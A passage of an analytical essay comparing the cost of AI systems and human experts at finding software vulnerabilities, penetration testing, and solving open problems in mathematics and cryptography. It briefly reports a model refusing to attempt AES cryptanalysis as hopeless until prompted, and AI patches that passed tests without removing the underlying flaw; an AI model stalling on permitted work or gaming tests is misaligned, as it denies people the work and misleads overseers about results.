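A single audit is too small a sample for a human baseline, but the Open Source Technology Improvement Fund (OSTIF), a nonprofit that has organised more than a hundred audits, publishes totals for whole programmes. OSTIF's *2025 Annual Report* lists $2.8 million in spending that year and 24 published audits, with 231 findings that affected security. Sixteen were critical or high in severity, and 34 were medium.

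The table compares this with three programmes that OSTIF ran for particular funders, and with the OpenSSL audit. OSTIF's *Report on Open Source Security Audits 2024-2025* covers work for the Sovereign Tech Agency, a public body in Berlin. Its *CNCF Managed Audit Program Report 2025* (2025) covers work for the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which supports software for running online services. The Amazon figures come from OSTIF's description of its programmes, which gives an average of $74,000 per audit across ten audits.

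| Programme | Spending | All findings | Medium or worse | Critical or high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of OSTIF, 2025 | $2.8 million | 231, at $12,100 each | 50, at $56,000 | 16, at $175,000 |
| Sovereign Tech Agency, 2024–25 | $642,000 | 66, at $9,700 | 27, at $23,800 | 6, at $107,000 |
| CNCF, 2025 | Over $500,000 | 112, at $4,500 or more | 38, at $13,200 or more | 13, at $38,500 or more |
| Amazon Web Services, 2022–23 | About $740,000 | Not given | Not given | 19, at $38,900 |
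| OpenSSL, 2023 | $127,968 | 24, at $5,300 | 4, at $32,000 | None |

Each price is the whole budget divided by the number of findings in that column, with none of the budget assigned to other findings. The programmes overlap, so their totals can't be added together.

Whether AI looks much cheaper than human auditors can depend on which row it is compared with. In the invented example earlier, the agent found 12 real flaws for $48,000, or $4,000 each. That is a third of OSTIF's average for 2025 but only slightly below the CNCF figure. If most of the flaws the agent found were minor and those the auditors found were not, the agent might not be cheaper.

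### Why the prices differ so much

Some of the variation comes from chance. Three of the six critical or high findings in the Sovereign Tech Agency programme came from one project, conda-forge, which distributes software packages. If the auditors had found none there, the cost per critical or high finding would have doubled to $214,000.

The condition of the software matters at least as much. Alpha-Omega gave the operating system FreeBSD $137,500, only slightly more than the OpenSSL audit cost, for a code audit and a review of how its developers work. Alpha-Omega's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) says that the auditors found critical flaws, some of which could let an attacker break out of a virtual machine and take over the computer running it. These findings don't show that FreeBSD's auditors were better than OpenSSL's, because the two teams searched different code. In the Sovereign Tech Agency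 programme, an audit of part of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, produced only two informational findings. If an AI system found ten flaws in a neglected program, that would not show it was better than the curl auditors, regardless of what it cost.

The budgets also pay for more than searching for vulnerabilities. OSTIF's overhead is 13%, and removing it lowers the 2025 price of a critical or high finding from $175,000 to about $152,000. The remaining 87% covers choosing the auditors, testing, writing reports, helping with repairs and checking that they work. Developers fixed every finding of medium severity or worse. Any comparison between an AI system's cost and these prices therefore has to include the cost of validating and repairing what the system finds.

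Auditors often leave testing tools behind as well. In the Sovereign Tech Agency programme, they wrote 26 new fuzzers for Jackson, a set of tools for handling data. Work on LLVM, which programmers use to build compilers, increased the code its fuzzers covered from 1.1 million to 2.4 million lines. Such tools can keep finding flaws for years, but the audit's total doesn't include those later flaws. Montazery (2024), in *Improving Security Posture of Critical Open Source Projects*, reports that OSTIF's costs averaged $6,592 per repair or new tool and $74,000 per audit, or about 11 repairs or tools per audit.

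The 2025 total may also include money for unfinished work. Divided among the 24 published audits, the $2.8 million comes to about $117,000 each, well above the earlier average of $74,000. OSTIF had another 25 projects under way in January 2026. If the $2.8 million paid for part of that work, the price per finding was lower than $12,100.

These averages don't show how much the next dollar spent on audits would find. A second audit of OpenSSL might find less than the first, or more if a new team looked somewhere else. Alpha-Omega considers audits cost-effective, mainly because they encourage projects to take security seriously, but it says its measurement of impact is "still largely anecdotal".

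### What bug bounties add

A bug bounty is a reward an organisation pays outsiders for each valid flaw they report. Bounties look far cheaper than audits. In *curl bug-bounty stats*, curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, reports $84,260 in rewards for 69 vulnerabilities over about five and a half years, an average of $1,220 each. In 2013, SecurityWeek reported that a study of the Chrome and Firefox programmes found bounties between two and hundreds of times more cost-effective than hiring security researchers.

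Much of the difference arises because auditors are paid even for weeks in which they find nothing, while bounty hunters are paid only when they find something. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) points out that the price of a bounty is not the cost of producing a validated finding. Comparing the full cost of an AI system, including its failed runs, with the average bounty would therefore be unfair to the AI.

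The organisation also has to check the reports it receives. Of curl's 477 reports, 73 described real vulnerabilities, 92 described ordinary bugs, and 311 described neither. Stenberg writes that his team dismissed most of the worst reports within minutes, but that long, plausible ones could take much longer. If each report took an average of one hour at $150 an hour, checking cost about $71,600, nearly as much as the rewards. Stenberg explains in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* that curl ended the programme in January 2026 to try to stop the flood of bad reports.

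Bounties, unlike audits, offer evidence on what happens when the price rises. In July 2024, Google roughly tripled its top rewards. Wang, Banchio and colleagues (2025), in *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties*, compared the reports before and after. For bugs of high or critical severity, the average reward rose from $2,292 to $7,558, and the number of bugs rose from 9.88 to 15.33 a month. Google's monthly spending on them therefore rose from about $22,600 to $115,900. The 5.45 additional bugs a month cost about $17,100 each, more than twice the new average reward, because Google also paid the higher price for bugs it would have received anyway.

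Wang and colleagues could not rule out other causes for the increase in severe bugs. If some of the increase would have happened without the higher rewards, each extra bug attributable to them cost even more. They also found that the number of newcomers hardly changed, although a small group of them was unusually productive. The higher rewards attracted scarce experts to Google, but some may have come from other companies' programmes, so the field as a whole may have gained less than Google did.

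Even a correct price per flaw doesn't show how much each flaw matters. Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues (2023) argue in *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* that a report is worth most when an attacker would otherwise have found the flaw before the defenders did. They found that a second person independently reported about 9% of flaws in the versions of Chromium and Firefox that ordinary people use. That share would be higher if developers took longer to fix flaws, since a fix ends the chance of a second discovery. Still, many of the flaws that people are paid to find may be ones no attacker was about to exploit.

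Low overlap also affects how to spend a human budget. Atefi and colleagues found that outside hunters and companies' own security teams discovered different types of flaw. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (2016), a study of bounty programmes, found that each person's chance of finding another bug in the same program fell quickly, while programmes with more participants found disproportionately more bugs. Programmes with more bugs to find may attract more people, so the second result doesn't prove that adding people causes the increase. But it is still a good reason to test several small teams as well as one large audit, because a human baseline that spends the whole budget on one firm may understate what people could find for the money.

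## Do AI systems find more security flaws than people on the same budget?

Anthropic has published some of the costs of using Claude Mythos Preview, the model behind the 271 Firefox fixes, to find security flaws. The company announced the model in April 2026 but did not release it to the public, because it had no safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse. It gave selected companies and open-source developers access through Project Glasswing.

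Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, describe a search for flaws in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. They ran Claude Mythos Preview about a thousand times. In each run, it read code, tested suspected flaws on the running program and wrote a report if it found a flaw. To reduce repetition, each run focused on a different file, starting with those the model had rated most likely to contain flaws. The whole search cost under $20,000. It found a 27-year-old flaw that could let an attacker crash a machine remotely, and produced several dozen other findings.

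The run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost under $50. Carlini and colleagues warn that this number makes sense only with hindsight. With one such flaw in about a thousand runs, the cost-of-pass is about $20,000. This estimate is also rough, because it depends on a single success. If every run had the same chance of finding such a flaw, the 95% confidence interval would be about $3,600 to $790,000.

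The $20,000 spent on the OpenBSD search would buy 50 hours of human work at the 2023 OpenSSL audit's rate of $400 an hour. An auditor working at Aumasson and Vennard's pace would read about 8,300 lines in that time, a tiny part of an operating system. The search cost about a quarter as much as the average OSTIF audit, which was $74,000.

The $20,000 covers the runs but not the specialists who check the findings. Suppose a specialist charging $400 an hour spent three hours on each of 40 findings. Checking would cost $48,000 and bring the total to $68,000, close to the price of an average audit. If all 40 findings were real, each would cost $1,700, well below the $12,100 per finding in OSTIF's 2025 audits. If only ten were real, each would cost $6,800, more than the roughly $4,500 in the CNCF programme.

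Checking may be cheaper for the flaws Anthropic concentrated on, most of which are errors in how a program uses memory. An automatic tool can confirm that such an error occurs, though a person still has to judge whether it threatens security. Carlini and colleagues found no false positives with this tool when they searched FFmpeg, a widely used video library. The search cost about $10,000 over several hundred runs. It found several important flaws and a 16-year-old one that years of automated testing had missed, though Anthropic did not consider the older flaw critical.

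These figures are good evidence that AI is now the cheaper way to search a large program broadly, since no human team could read that much code for the price. They don't show that AI finds more serious flaws per dollar, because there is no result from human auditors given $68,000 to search the same version of OpenBSD. Anthropic also chose which searches to describe. If other searches cost as much and found little, finding a flaw of the same importance costs more than $20,000 on average.

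### Old flaws in OpenSSL

People have audited OpenSSL several times, so it is a better test than most software of whether AI finds flaws that human auditors miss. In January 2026 the OpenSSL project released fixes for 12 flaws, and AISLE, a company that sells an AI system for finding and repairing flaws, had found all 12. The technical head of the OpenSSL Foundation confirmed this. One flaw was of high severity, one moderate and ten low. AISLE found six more flaws that the project repaired before the faulty code reached users.

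Some of the flaws dated back as far as 1998, so the auditors of 2015, 2019 and 2023 could have found them. All 12 received CVEs, whereas the eight-week audit in 2023 found nothing that received one. But at least one flaw was in a signature method that OpenSSL added only in 2025, so the earlier auditors could not have found it. They also concentrated on certain parts of the library, while the flaws AISLE found were spread over at least eight parts.

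The comparison depends on what AISLE spent, which it has not disclosed. If the search cost $127,968, the same as the 2023 audit, each CVE cost about $10,700 and AISLE clearly did better than the auditors. AISLE names four researchers who contributed and says the search began in August 2025. If all four had worked on it full time for five months at $150 an hour, their labour alone would have cost about $520,000, enough for four such audits. The real figure is probably much lower, because the company was searching many other projects in the same period. Four audits by different teams might also have found flaws with CVEs, but one audit that found none is too little evidence to estimate how many.

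AI searches can also duplicate one another. VulnCheck, a security company that tracks known flaws, describes an OpenSSL flaw that AISLE had found and fixed well before Anthropic reported it. Finding a flaw again adds nothing to the software's security, so counting duplicates makes the second searcher's cost per useful finding look lower than it is.

### The scan of curl

The result on curl looks much worse for AI. In May 2026, a Mythos Preview scan of its roughly 176,000 lines of code reported five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Garrity (2026) recounts in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* that curl's developers found three false positives, one ordinary bug, and only one real vulnerability, which was of low severity.

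However, other AI tools had already searched curl, and their reports had led to 200 to 300 fixes in the months before the scan. The apple-picking model predicts a poor result in this situation, because the flaws that AI finds most easily are already gone. Paid human reviewers had also found little in curl. OSTIF's audit of part of it produced only two informational findings.

Curl still had other flaws. By late June, AISLE had found six of the 18 that curl had recently disclosed, according to Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026). In *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, Stenberg (2026) announced that the October release would fix 22, including one serious enough to bring the release forward. The Mythos scan must have missed some of these flaws, unless all of them entered the code after May. They can't serve as a human baseline, because many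 of the outside researchers who send reports to curl now use AI.

Neither curl's developers nor Anthropic published the cost of the scan. Finding one low-severity flaw would be a good result for $50 but a poor one for $20,000. The OpenBSD search took a thousand runs. If the curl scan was much smaller, its result mainly shows what can be found on a small budget in a program that has already been searched thoroughly.

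### Cheaper models that know where to look

Critics of Anthropic argue that much cheaper models can find the same flaws. Stanislav Fort tested this in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* for AISLE, which competes with Anthropic in AI security. Fort took the short, self-contained piece of code containing one of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, in the operating system FreeBSD, and gave it to eight small or inexpensive models. All eight spotted the flaw. One of them cost $0.11 per million tokens. Compare the Cloud's *The AI cybersecurity cost equation that the Anthropic Mythos debate is missing* puts Mythos Preview at $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, and describes this as over 1,000 times the price for identical results.

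Mythos Preview had to find the function first, so the results were not equivalent. The OpenBSD flaw was also much harder for the cheap models. Only one of the eight worked out the whole problem and one other solved part of it, even though the prompt hinted at the type of error. The security company Semgrep ran a test closer to Anthropic's, giving several models the right file and a general instruction to find vulnerabilities. None of them found either flaw, and most still failed when Semgrep pointed out the function.

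Fort acknowledges that the tests did not involve searching a whole program. In a follow-up, he gave six models the repaired version of the FreeBSD function three times each. Five of them reported a nonexistent flaw at least once, and three did so every time.

False alarms can make a cheap model expensive to use. Suppose a program has 20,000 functions and only one contains a serious flaw. A cheap model reads them all for $20 but wrongly flags a tenth of the sound ones, producing about 2,000 false alarms. If a specialist at $150 an hour spends an hour on each, checking them costs $300,000. A model that charges $20,000 for the same job but wrongly flags only one function in 200 produces about 100 false alarms. Checking those costs $15,000, for a total of $35,000.

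Fort concludes that the surrounding system, which narrows the search and filters out false alarms, matters more than the model. AISLE's results partly support this, because the company used a mixture of models to find flaws and Anthropic's were not consistently the best. If a filter removed 95% of the cheap model's false alarms, 100 would remain, and the whole search would cost about $15,000 plus the cost of the filter. The AI side of a cost-matched comparison should therefore be the cheapest complete system that does the job, whichever model it uses. Anyone who tells the AI where to look should also tell the human auditors, since an expert can read one suspicious function in far less time than an operating system.

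### Checking and fixing what AI finds

By May 22, 2026, Anthropic's scans of open-source software had found 23,019 possible flaws. Outside security firms had reviewed 1,900 of them and confirmed 1,726. The later figures in the table come from the public dashboard that Anthropic (2026) updated on November 2.

| Stage | May 22 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
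| Confirmed | 1,726 (90.8%) | 6,009 (94.2%) |
| Reported to developers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

Between the two dates, the firms reviewed about 27 findings a day while the models added about 91. By November, some 31,600 findings still lacked an outside review, up from about 21,100 in May. At the same pace, the firms would need more than three years to clear them, even if the models found nothing new. If each review took three hours at $150 an hour, clearing the backlog would cost $14 million, more than the $12.5 million that the Linux Foundation announced in March for open-source security. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) names human capacity to validate findings as the bottleneck.

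The 94.2% confirmation rate is a poor estimate of the share of the 37,966 findings that are worth fixing. Up to May, reviewers had mostly checked findings that the model rated high or critical in severity, so the rest may have a different rate. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) also says that confirmed findings include duplicates and flaws that developers don't intend to fix.

The model also tends to overrate severity. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), by May reviewers had assessed 1,752 findings that the model rated high or critical. They judged 1,587 to be real but only 1,094 (62% of the total) to be that severe. Garrity compared the model's ratings with those of the software's developers, where both were public. The model rated 91.5% of these flaws high or critical, compared with 51.3% for the developers.

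Even so, experts seem to identify far more serious flaws per hour by checking AI findings than by searching by hand. If each review took three hours and 62% of reviews confirmed a high or critical flaw, a specialist would confirm one about every five hours. OSTIF's 2025 audits cost $175,000 per critical or high finding, which is equivalent to about 440 hours at $400 an hour. Even if each review took 30 hours, the specialist would need only about 48 hours per confirmed flaw. Differences in how people rate severity probably can't explain a gap this large.

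Part of the difference may come from the software. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 projects, and many of them may never have had a paid audit. Auditors might have found flaws faster in those projects than in the ones OSTIF chose. OSTIF's price also includes repairs. Developers fixed every finding of medium severity or worse in OSTIF's audits, but had patched only 629 of Anthropic's 5,087 reports by November. Many of those reports were recent, which explains some of the shortfall.

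Counts of fixed flaws vary. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports that VulnCheck found only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, which lists individual findings and is less complete than the dashboard. That is 0.6% of all 37,966 possible flaws, but most of those had not yet reached the people who would have to fix them.

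VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) also cites a rise in duplicates in the ledger, from 2 to 1,670 in two months. VulnCheck takes this as a sign that other people are finding the flaws while Anthropic's reports wait. But Anthropic labels a finding a duplicate when it is the same bug as another of its own findings, so the duplicates are little evidence of what outsiders found. They do show that Anthropic's separate runs often find the same flaw, so dividing a budget by the raw number of findings understates the cost of each distinct flaw.

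One response to the backlog is to let developers check the reports. In October, Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, which scans open-source projects whose developers sign up. Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* describes how curl joined at the end of that month and soon had 45 reports. Its developers rejected 19 of the first 34, confirmed six as low-severity vulnerabilities and had yet to decide on nine. Only 24% of the reports they had decided on were real vulnerabilities, far below the rate on Anthropic's dashboard, though curl is an unusually hard target. The service is free, but developers have to spend time rejecting reports.

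Repairs go faster when an organisation employs the people who write the code. Anthropic reports that business customers used another of its models, Claude Opus 4.7, to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, mostly in their own software. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs with Mythos Preview, 400 of them of high or critical severity, and its team considers the false-positive rate better than human testers'. A company that maintains its own code can expect far more repairs for its money than the open-source figures suggest.

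AI can also write patches, but someone has to check them. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had Opus 4.8 and ChatGPT 5.5 try to repair six difficult flaws under a range of conditions. Both models had a low success rate. Their patches often fixed only some of the faulty code, or passed the tests without removing the underlying problem. The models may well do better on easier flaws.

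### Ten professionals against ARTEMIS

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, from December 2025, allows a more direct comparison because people and agents attacked the same network. The researchers paid ten security professionals $2,000 each to spend at least ten hours looking for weaknesses in a university network of about 8,000 machines. They also tested existing agents and ARTEMIS, their own scaffolding, in which one model directs others and a separate component checks reports before submission.

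ARTEMIS ran in two versions, one using only GPT-5 and the other using several models from different companies. Each ran for 16 hours, but only findings from the first 10 hours counted towards its score, which combined their difficulty and severity.

| Participant | Rank | Valid reports | Score | Pay or running cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best professional | 1st | 13 of 13 | 111 | $2,000 |
| ARTEMIS with several models | 2nd | 9 of 11 | 95 | $944 |
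| Average of the ten professionals | | 6.9 of 7.1 | 61 | $2,000 |
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 7th | 6 of 11 | 53 | $291 |

The version of ARTEMIS that came second, ahead of nine of the ten professionals, cost $59 an hour, about the same as the $60 for a professional. An $18 version came seventh, and almost half of its reports were wrong, compared with about 3% of the professionals' reports. The paper's summary reports the second-place result alongside the $18 cost, though they belong to different versions.

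The $60 hourly rate is a salary divided by working hours, and hiring a security firm costs much more. The next table shows how many hours of human work each ARTEMIS budget buys at different rates. The $200 rate is what the participants earned if they worked exactly ten hours. The expected scores are calculated as if people earn points at a steady rate, which is roughly plausible because the professionals submitted findings throughout.

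| Hourly rate | $291 buys | Expected score (ARTEMIS: 53) | $944 buys | Expected score (ARTEMIS: 95) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $60 | 4.9 hours | 30 | 15.7 hours | 96 |
| $100 | 2.9 hours | 18 | 9.4 hours | 58 |
| $200 | 1.5 hours | 9 | 4.7 hours | 29 |
| $300 | 1.0 hour | 6 | 3.1 hours | 19 |

On these figures, the second-place version merely ties with people at the salary rate. The seventh-place version clearly beats them at every rate, so it was the better buy even though it did worse than half of the professionals. At $100 an hour or more, both versions are well ahead of people.

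The comparison is slightly unfair to ARTEMIS, because the costs cover all 16 hours but the scores cover only ten. If spending was steady, the scored part of the $944 run cost about $590. At $60 an hour, that would pay for just under ten hours of human work, in which people would score about 60, compared with 95 for ARTEMIS.

But the costs also leave out supervision. A member of the research team watched the agents at all times and could stop them, because a mistake might have damaged systems the university was using. Sixteen hours of supervision at $60 an hour would add $960 and bring the more expensive run to about $1,900. At the same rate, $1,900 would pay for three professionals for ten hours each, who together would probably have beaten ARTEMIS. If professionals charged $200 an hour, it would pay for less than ten hours of one professional's time, and ARTEMIS would still be ahead. The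 researchers used students as monitors, so their actual supervision cost was probably lower, and one person might be able to watch several agents.

The results at larger budgets are much less certain. Together, the ten professionals found 49 different vulnerabilities for $20,000 in pay. Most were found by only one or two people, so hiring more professionals kept adding new findings. The same $20,000 would pay for 21 runs of the more expensive ARTEMIS, but the study included only one. If more runs mostly found the same nine vulnerabilities, the professionals would have found far more for the same money.

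The agents' mistakes suggest that repeated runs would overlap a lot. ARTEMIS could not use graphical interfaces, and neither version found a serious flaw that eight of the ten professionals found by using one. When the researchers gave the GPT-5 version hints about four flaws it had missed, it found each of them at least once, so its main difficulty was choosing where to look. Both versions did find a flaw that no professional found, on an old server that modern web browsers would not open. A buyer with $20,000 would therefore probably do better to pay for a few agent runs and spend the rest on people.

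The study's small sample makes these estimates rough. The best professional had studied the network before the official start, so the winning score took more hours than the study recorded. Real penetration tests usually last one or two weeks, which could favour people if they keep finding new flaws after the agents stop. The models tested were much weaker than today's. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated multi-step attacks, so a newer agent would probably score higher on this network, though it might also cost more to run. In the study, the stronger version of ARTEMIS scored 1.8 times as high as the weaker one but cost 3.2 times as much.

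## How do AI results in mathematics and science compare with equally funded human work?

ARTEMIS and the ten professionals at least attacked the same network. The nearest equivalent in mathematics is the 2025 FrontierMath competition, where OpenAI's o4-mini beat the average human team but not the eight teams' pooled score. Epoch AI paid $2,200 in team prizes and $150 to each participant who didn't win a prize, about $6,000 in total. The table instead values the participants' time at $150 an hour.

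| Side | Solved, of 23 | Cost | Cost per solved question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average team | 4.4 (19%) | $3,400 | $770 |
| Eight teams, pooled | 8 (35%) | $27,000 | $3,400 |
| o4-mini, one run | 5 (22%) | Not published | Unknown |

If o4-mini cost $10 per question, its run cost $230, about 7% of the value of one team's time. It was almost certainly the better buy on a budget that small. The full $27,000 would have paid for more than a hundred runs, but they might not have solved many more questions. o4-mini solved five questions, each of which at least one team also solved, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro solved the same five. The other 18 were probably too hard for most AI models of the time, even with repeated attempts.

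The same money could also have bought better human results. Each team had about one person-hour per question, whereas Epoch AI estimates that a typical FrontierMath problem takes a researcher in the right field several hours, and the hardest ones several days. No team had specialists in all four advanced subjects. If Epoch AI had given each question to one suitable specialist, the same 180 hours would have allowed nearly eight hours per question. That might well have produced more than eight solutions, although 70% of the questions were research-level and some would have needed longer.

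In June 2026, after the competition, Epoch AI released a version of the benchmark that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. It has 338 problems, including 43 exceptionally difficult ones called Tier 4. GPT-6 Astra solved the last unsolved Tier 4 problem in September, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (henry, 2026). This result counts problems solved by any model in any run, so it doesn't show that one model can solve all 43 in a single run.

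### Rating a committee of experts

The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab uses the teams' pooled 35% in a scale that rates people and AI models together. It treats each group of people as another model and estimates the group's rating from published benchmark scores.

| Group | Rating | One of the scores behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Average human | 0.55 | 35% by crowd workers on MMLU, a test of general knowledge |
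| Skilled generalist | 1.54 | 22% on GPQA Diamond, outside their own field |
| Domain expert | 2.54 | 81% on GPQA Diamond, in their own field |
| Committee of domain experts | 2.97 | 35% on FrontierMath, pooled |
| Top performer | 4.53 | 90% by an Olympiad gold medallist on MATH, a set of competition problems |

The committee's lead of 0.43 over a single expert does not show the value of adding colleagues, because the two groups took different tests and the FrontierMath "committee" was eight teams that never worked together. The only other score behind the committee's rating is the rate at which finance experts agreed with one another, which is not a test result. The scale also leaves out cost, so a score above 2.97 does not show that a model could beat a committee with the same budget.

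GPT-5, the strongest model in the Lab's data, was rated 2.81. The Lab forecast that models would reach the top performers' level around October 2027. That date now looks too late, because AI systems have since solved problems that every top performer had failed to solve.

### HAWK

When nobody has solved a problem before, an AI result can be compared only with the history of people not solving it. HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a way of proving who sent an electronic message, designed to withstand attacks by quantum computers. Its designers include researchers at Leiden and at a Dutch research centre, according to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026). HAWK was a candidate to become a US standard and had survived two years of expert review.

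Claude Mythos Preview then found a better attack in 60 hours for about $100,000, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). HAWK's security depends on a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Earlier researchers had proved that a certain kind of symmetry in the lattice would permit an attack, but had not settled whether an attacker could find such a symmetry. The model found one, which cut the expected work of recovering a key for the smallest version of HAWK from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions remain impractical to break.

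One researcher, who knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert in lattices, worked with the model for a week, mostly managing the project. At $150 an hour, a 40-hour week adds $6,000, bringing the total to $106,000. That would buy about 700 hours of a specialist's time at the same rate. The cost-matched baseline is therefore what a lattice specialist would have found after more than four months on HAWK alone.

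HAWK's two years of expert review can't show how the AI compares with equally funded people, because nobody appears to have recorded how many hours the reviewers spent on it. They also had other candidates to study, so the review could have involved very different amounts of work. If five people each spent two weeks on HAWK, the review took 400 hours, worth $60,000, and the AI may have succeeded partly because Anthropic spent more. If twenty people each spent three months on it, the review took about 10,000 hours, worth $1.5 million, and the AI did far better than people for the money.

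The same model also improved an attack on a weakened version of the AES cipher. The new attack is 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best, though still far from practical. This result also cost about $100,000, but it was much harder to check. Anyone can test the HAWK attack by running it, but the AES attack is too slow to run, and two of Anthropic's researchers needed nearly a month to become confident in it. If the checking took 300 hours, it added $45,000 to the cost. The researchers were learning the field as they went, so a cryptographer would have needed less time.

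Cryptography Engineering's *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) calls the two results "very different in quality", so $100,000 doesn't buy a standard amount of cryptographic research. It also isn't Anthropic's average cost for a discovery this important. Anthropic describes these as its two strongest attacks and reports smaller gains against several other ciphers, but doesn't say what those searches cost. If it took ten searches at $100,000 each to produce the two strong attacks, each strong attack cost $500,000.

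### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether a smooth flow could break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for an answer. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that a smooth flow can break down in this way when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. About 10,000 agents found the proof in 88 hours. Another model took 17 more hours to write it in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step.

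OpenAI executives put the cost at "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Willison's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives a rough check based on token counts. The agents produced about 300 billion tokens across all the problems they tried, which would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. Navier–Stokes took 130 billion of them, or $6.5 million. The agents used a newer, unreleased model whose running costs are unknown, and the calculation leaves out the tokens they read.

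At $150 an hour, $6.5 million buys about 43,000 hours, or nearly 22 years of one mathematician's work. Very few people already knew the right method, so the money could not have hired 22 of them for a year. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traces the method to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. They combine an infinite sequence of flows that don't break down to build one that does. By 2023, they had done this for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, but only with an irregular outside force. The main remaining obstacle was making the force smooth. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official statement of the prize problem, called the two the heroes of the story.

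Their published work is free to both sides, so it is left out of both sides' costs. Because that work already existed, the $6.5 million paid for the last step of a promising human strategy. Comparing that sum with everything people had spent on the problem since the 1930s would be a mistake.

The closest thing to a human alternative is work by Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. They spent almost a year on related problems with a lot of help from AI models, including OpenAI's. By August 22, they had a computer-checked proof that the Euler equations can break down under a smooth force. If both worked full time, their labour cost about $600,000, less than a tenth of $6.5 million. They had not solved the prize problem, but it seems quite possible that a small expert team with AI tools would have solved it for a few million dollars.

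There is also a dispute over credit. OpenAI started work on September 1, after hearing rumours that someone had solved two of the Clay Institute's prize problems, and later realised that the rumours concerned Buckmaster and Alpöge. Scientific American (2026) reports Buckmaster's claim that OpenAI sent its first prompt only after information about his and Alpöge's work had reached the company. Buckmaster also asked whether OpenAI had trained the model on the pair's sessions with its coding tool. OpenAI replies that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the work before it became public, and it acknowledges that the pair were first to obtain the Euler result with a smooth force. It says it cannot rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products helped improve its models, but considers this unlikely.

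The dispute also affects the comparison of costs. A sponsor can use a rumour that a problem has been solved to decide where to spend, and Willison suggests that such a rumour might now be enough to trigger millions of dollars of AI spending. For a fair comparison, the human team should start with the same rumour. If the pair's sessions did improve the model, the cost of the AI result should include some of their year's work.

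OpenAI was unusually open about its other attempts. Its agents tried every unsolved prize problem and a few easier ones. After about 100 agents settled a version of the Euler problem with no outside force, OpenAI moved agents from the other prize problems to Navier–Stokes. At Willison's price, the two solutions cost $15 million, including work on problems the agents did not solve.

### The missing record of human effort

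For both HAWK and Navier–Stokes, the human effort is poorly documented. A company can add up the tokens its agents used in a week, but human work on an open problem stretches over years or decades, and the people who do it also teach, sit on committees and work on other things. They rarely record their hours, and few write up the approaches that failed.

A problem may also go untried because it seems hopeless. Mythos Preview avoided AES for this reason, insisting that nobody could improve on existing attacks, until a researcher told it to look for genuinely new ideas. Mathematicians don't usually have a sponsor who pays them to keep working on such a problem.

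Reports of AI results usually leave out the failed attempts. For OpenAI's release of October 6, 2026, however, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that there were 372 results from about 4,000 open problems. OpenAI counts 63% of the results as full solutions and another 27% as solutions of special cases. Leech and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that each result cost $100 to $1,000 in computing. If each failed attempt cost as much, the total was between $400,000 and $4 million, or about $1,700 to $17,000 per full solution.

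For the same money, people would have to solve one open problem per 11 to 114 hours of work. Few mathematicians could keep that up, even if they chose the problems themselves, so AI clearly does better on an equal budget in this case. Human labour added little to the AI's cost, since OpenAI says that almost all the results came from one agent and one prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). The estimate doesn't cover the most famous result, which excludes part of the region where the Riemann hypothesis could have failed. OpenAI used a different procedure for that result and probably spent far more on it.

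Checking the results may have cost as much as the computing. Lean proofs accompany 42% of them, which leaves about 216 for people to check. If a specialist needed a week for each, the total would be $1.3 million. Some AI proofs are also very hard to read. Buckmaster called the first one Alpöge sent "the most horrendous I have ever read". A buyer who wants to understand a proof, not just know that it is correct, should count the cost of rewriting it. Six months of rewriting by three mathematicians would add only $450,000 to the cost of the Navier–Stokes result, but even one week of rewriting would cost several times as much as the computing behind a typical October result.

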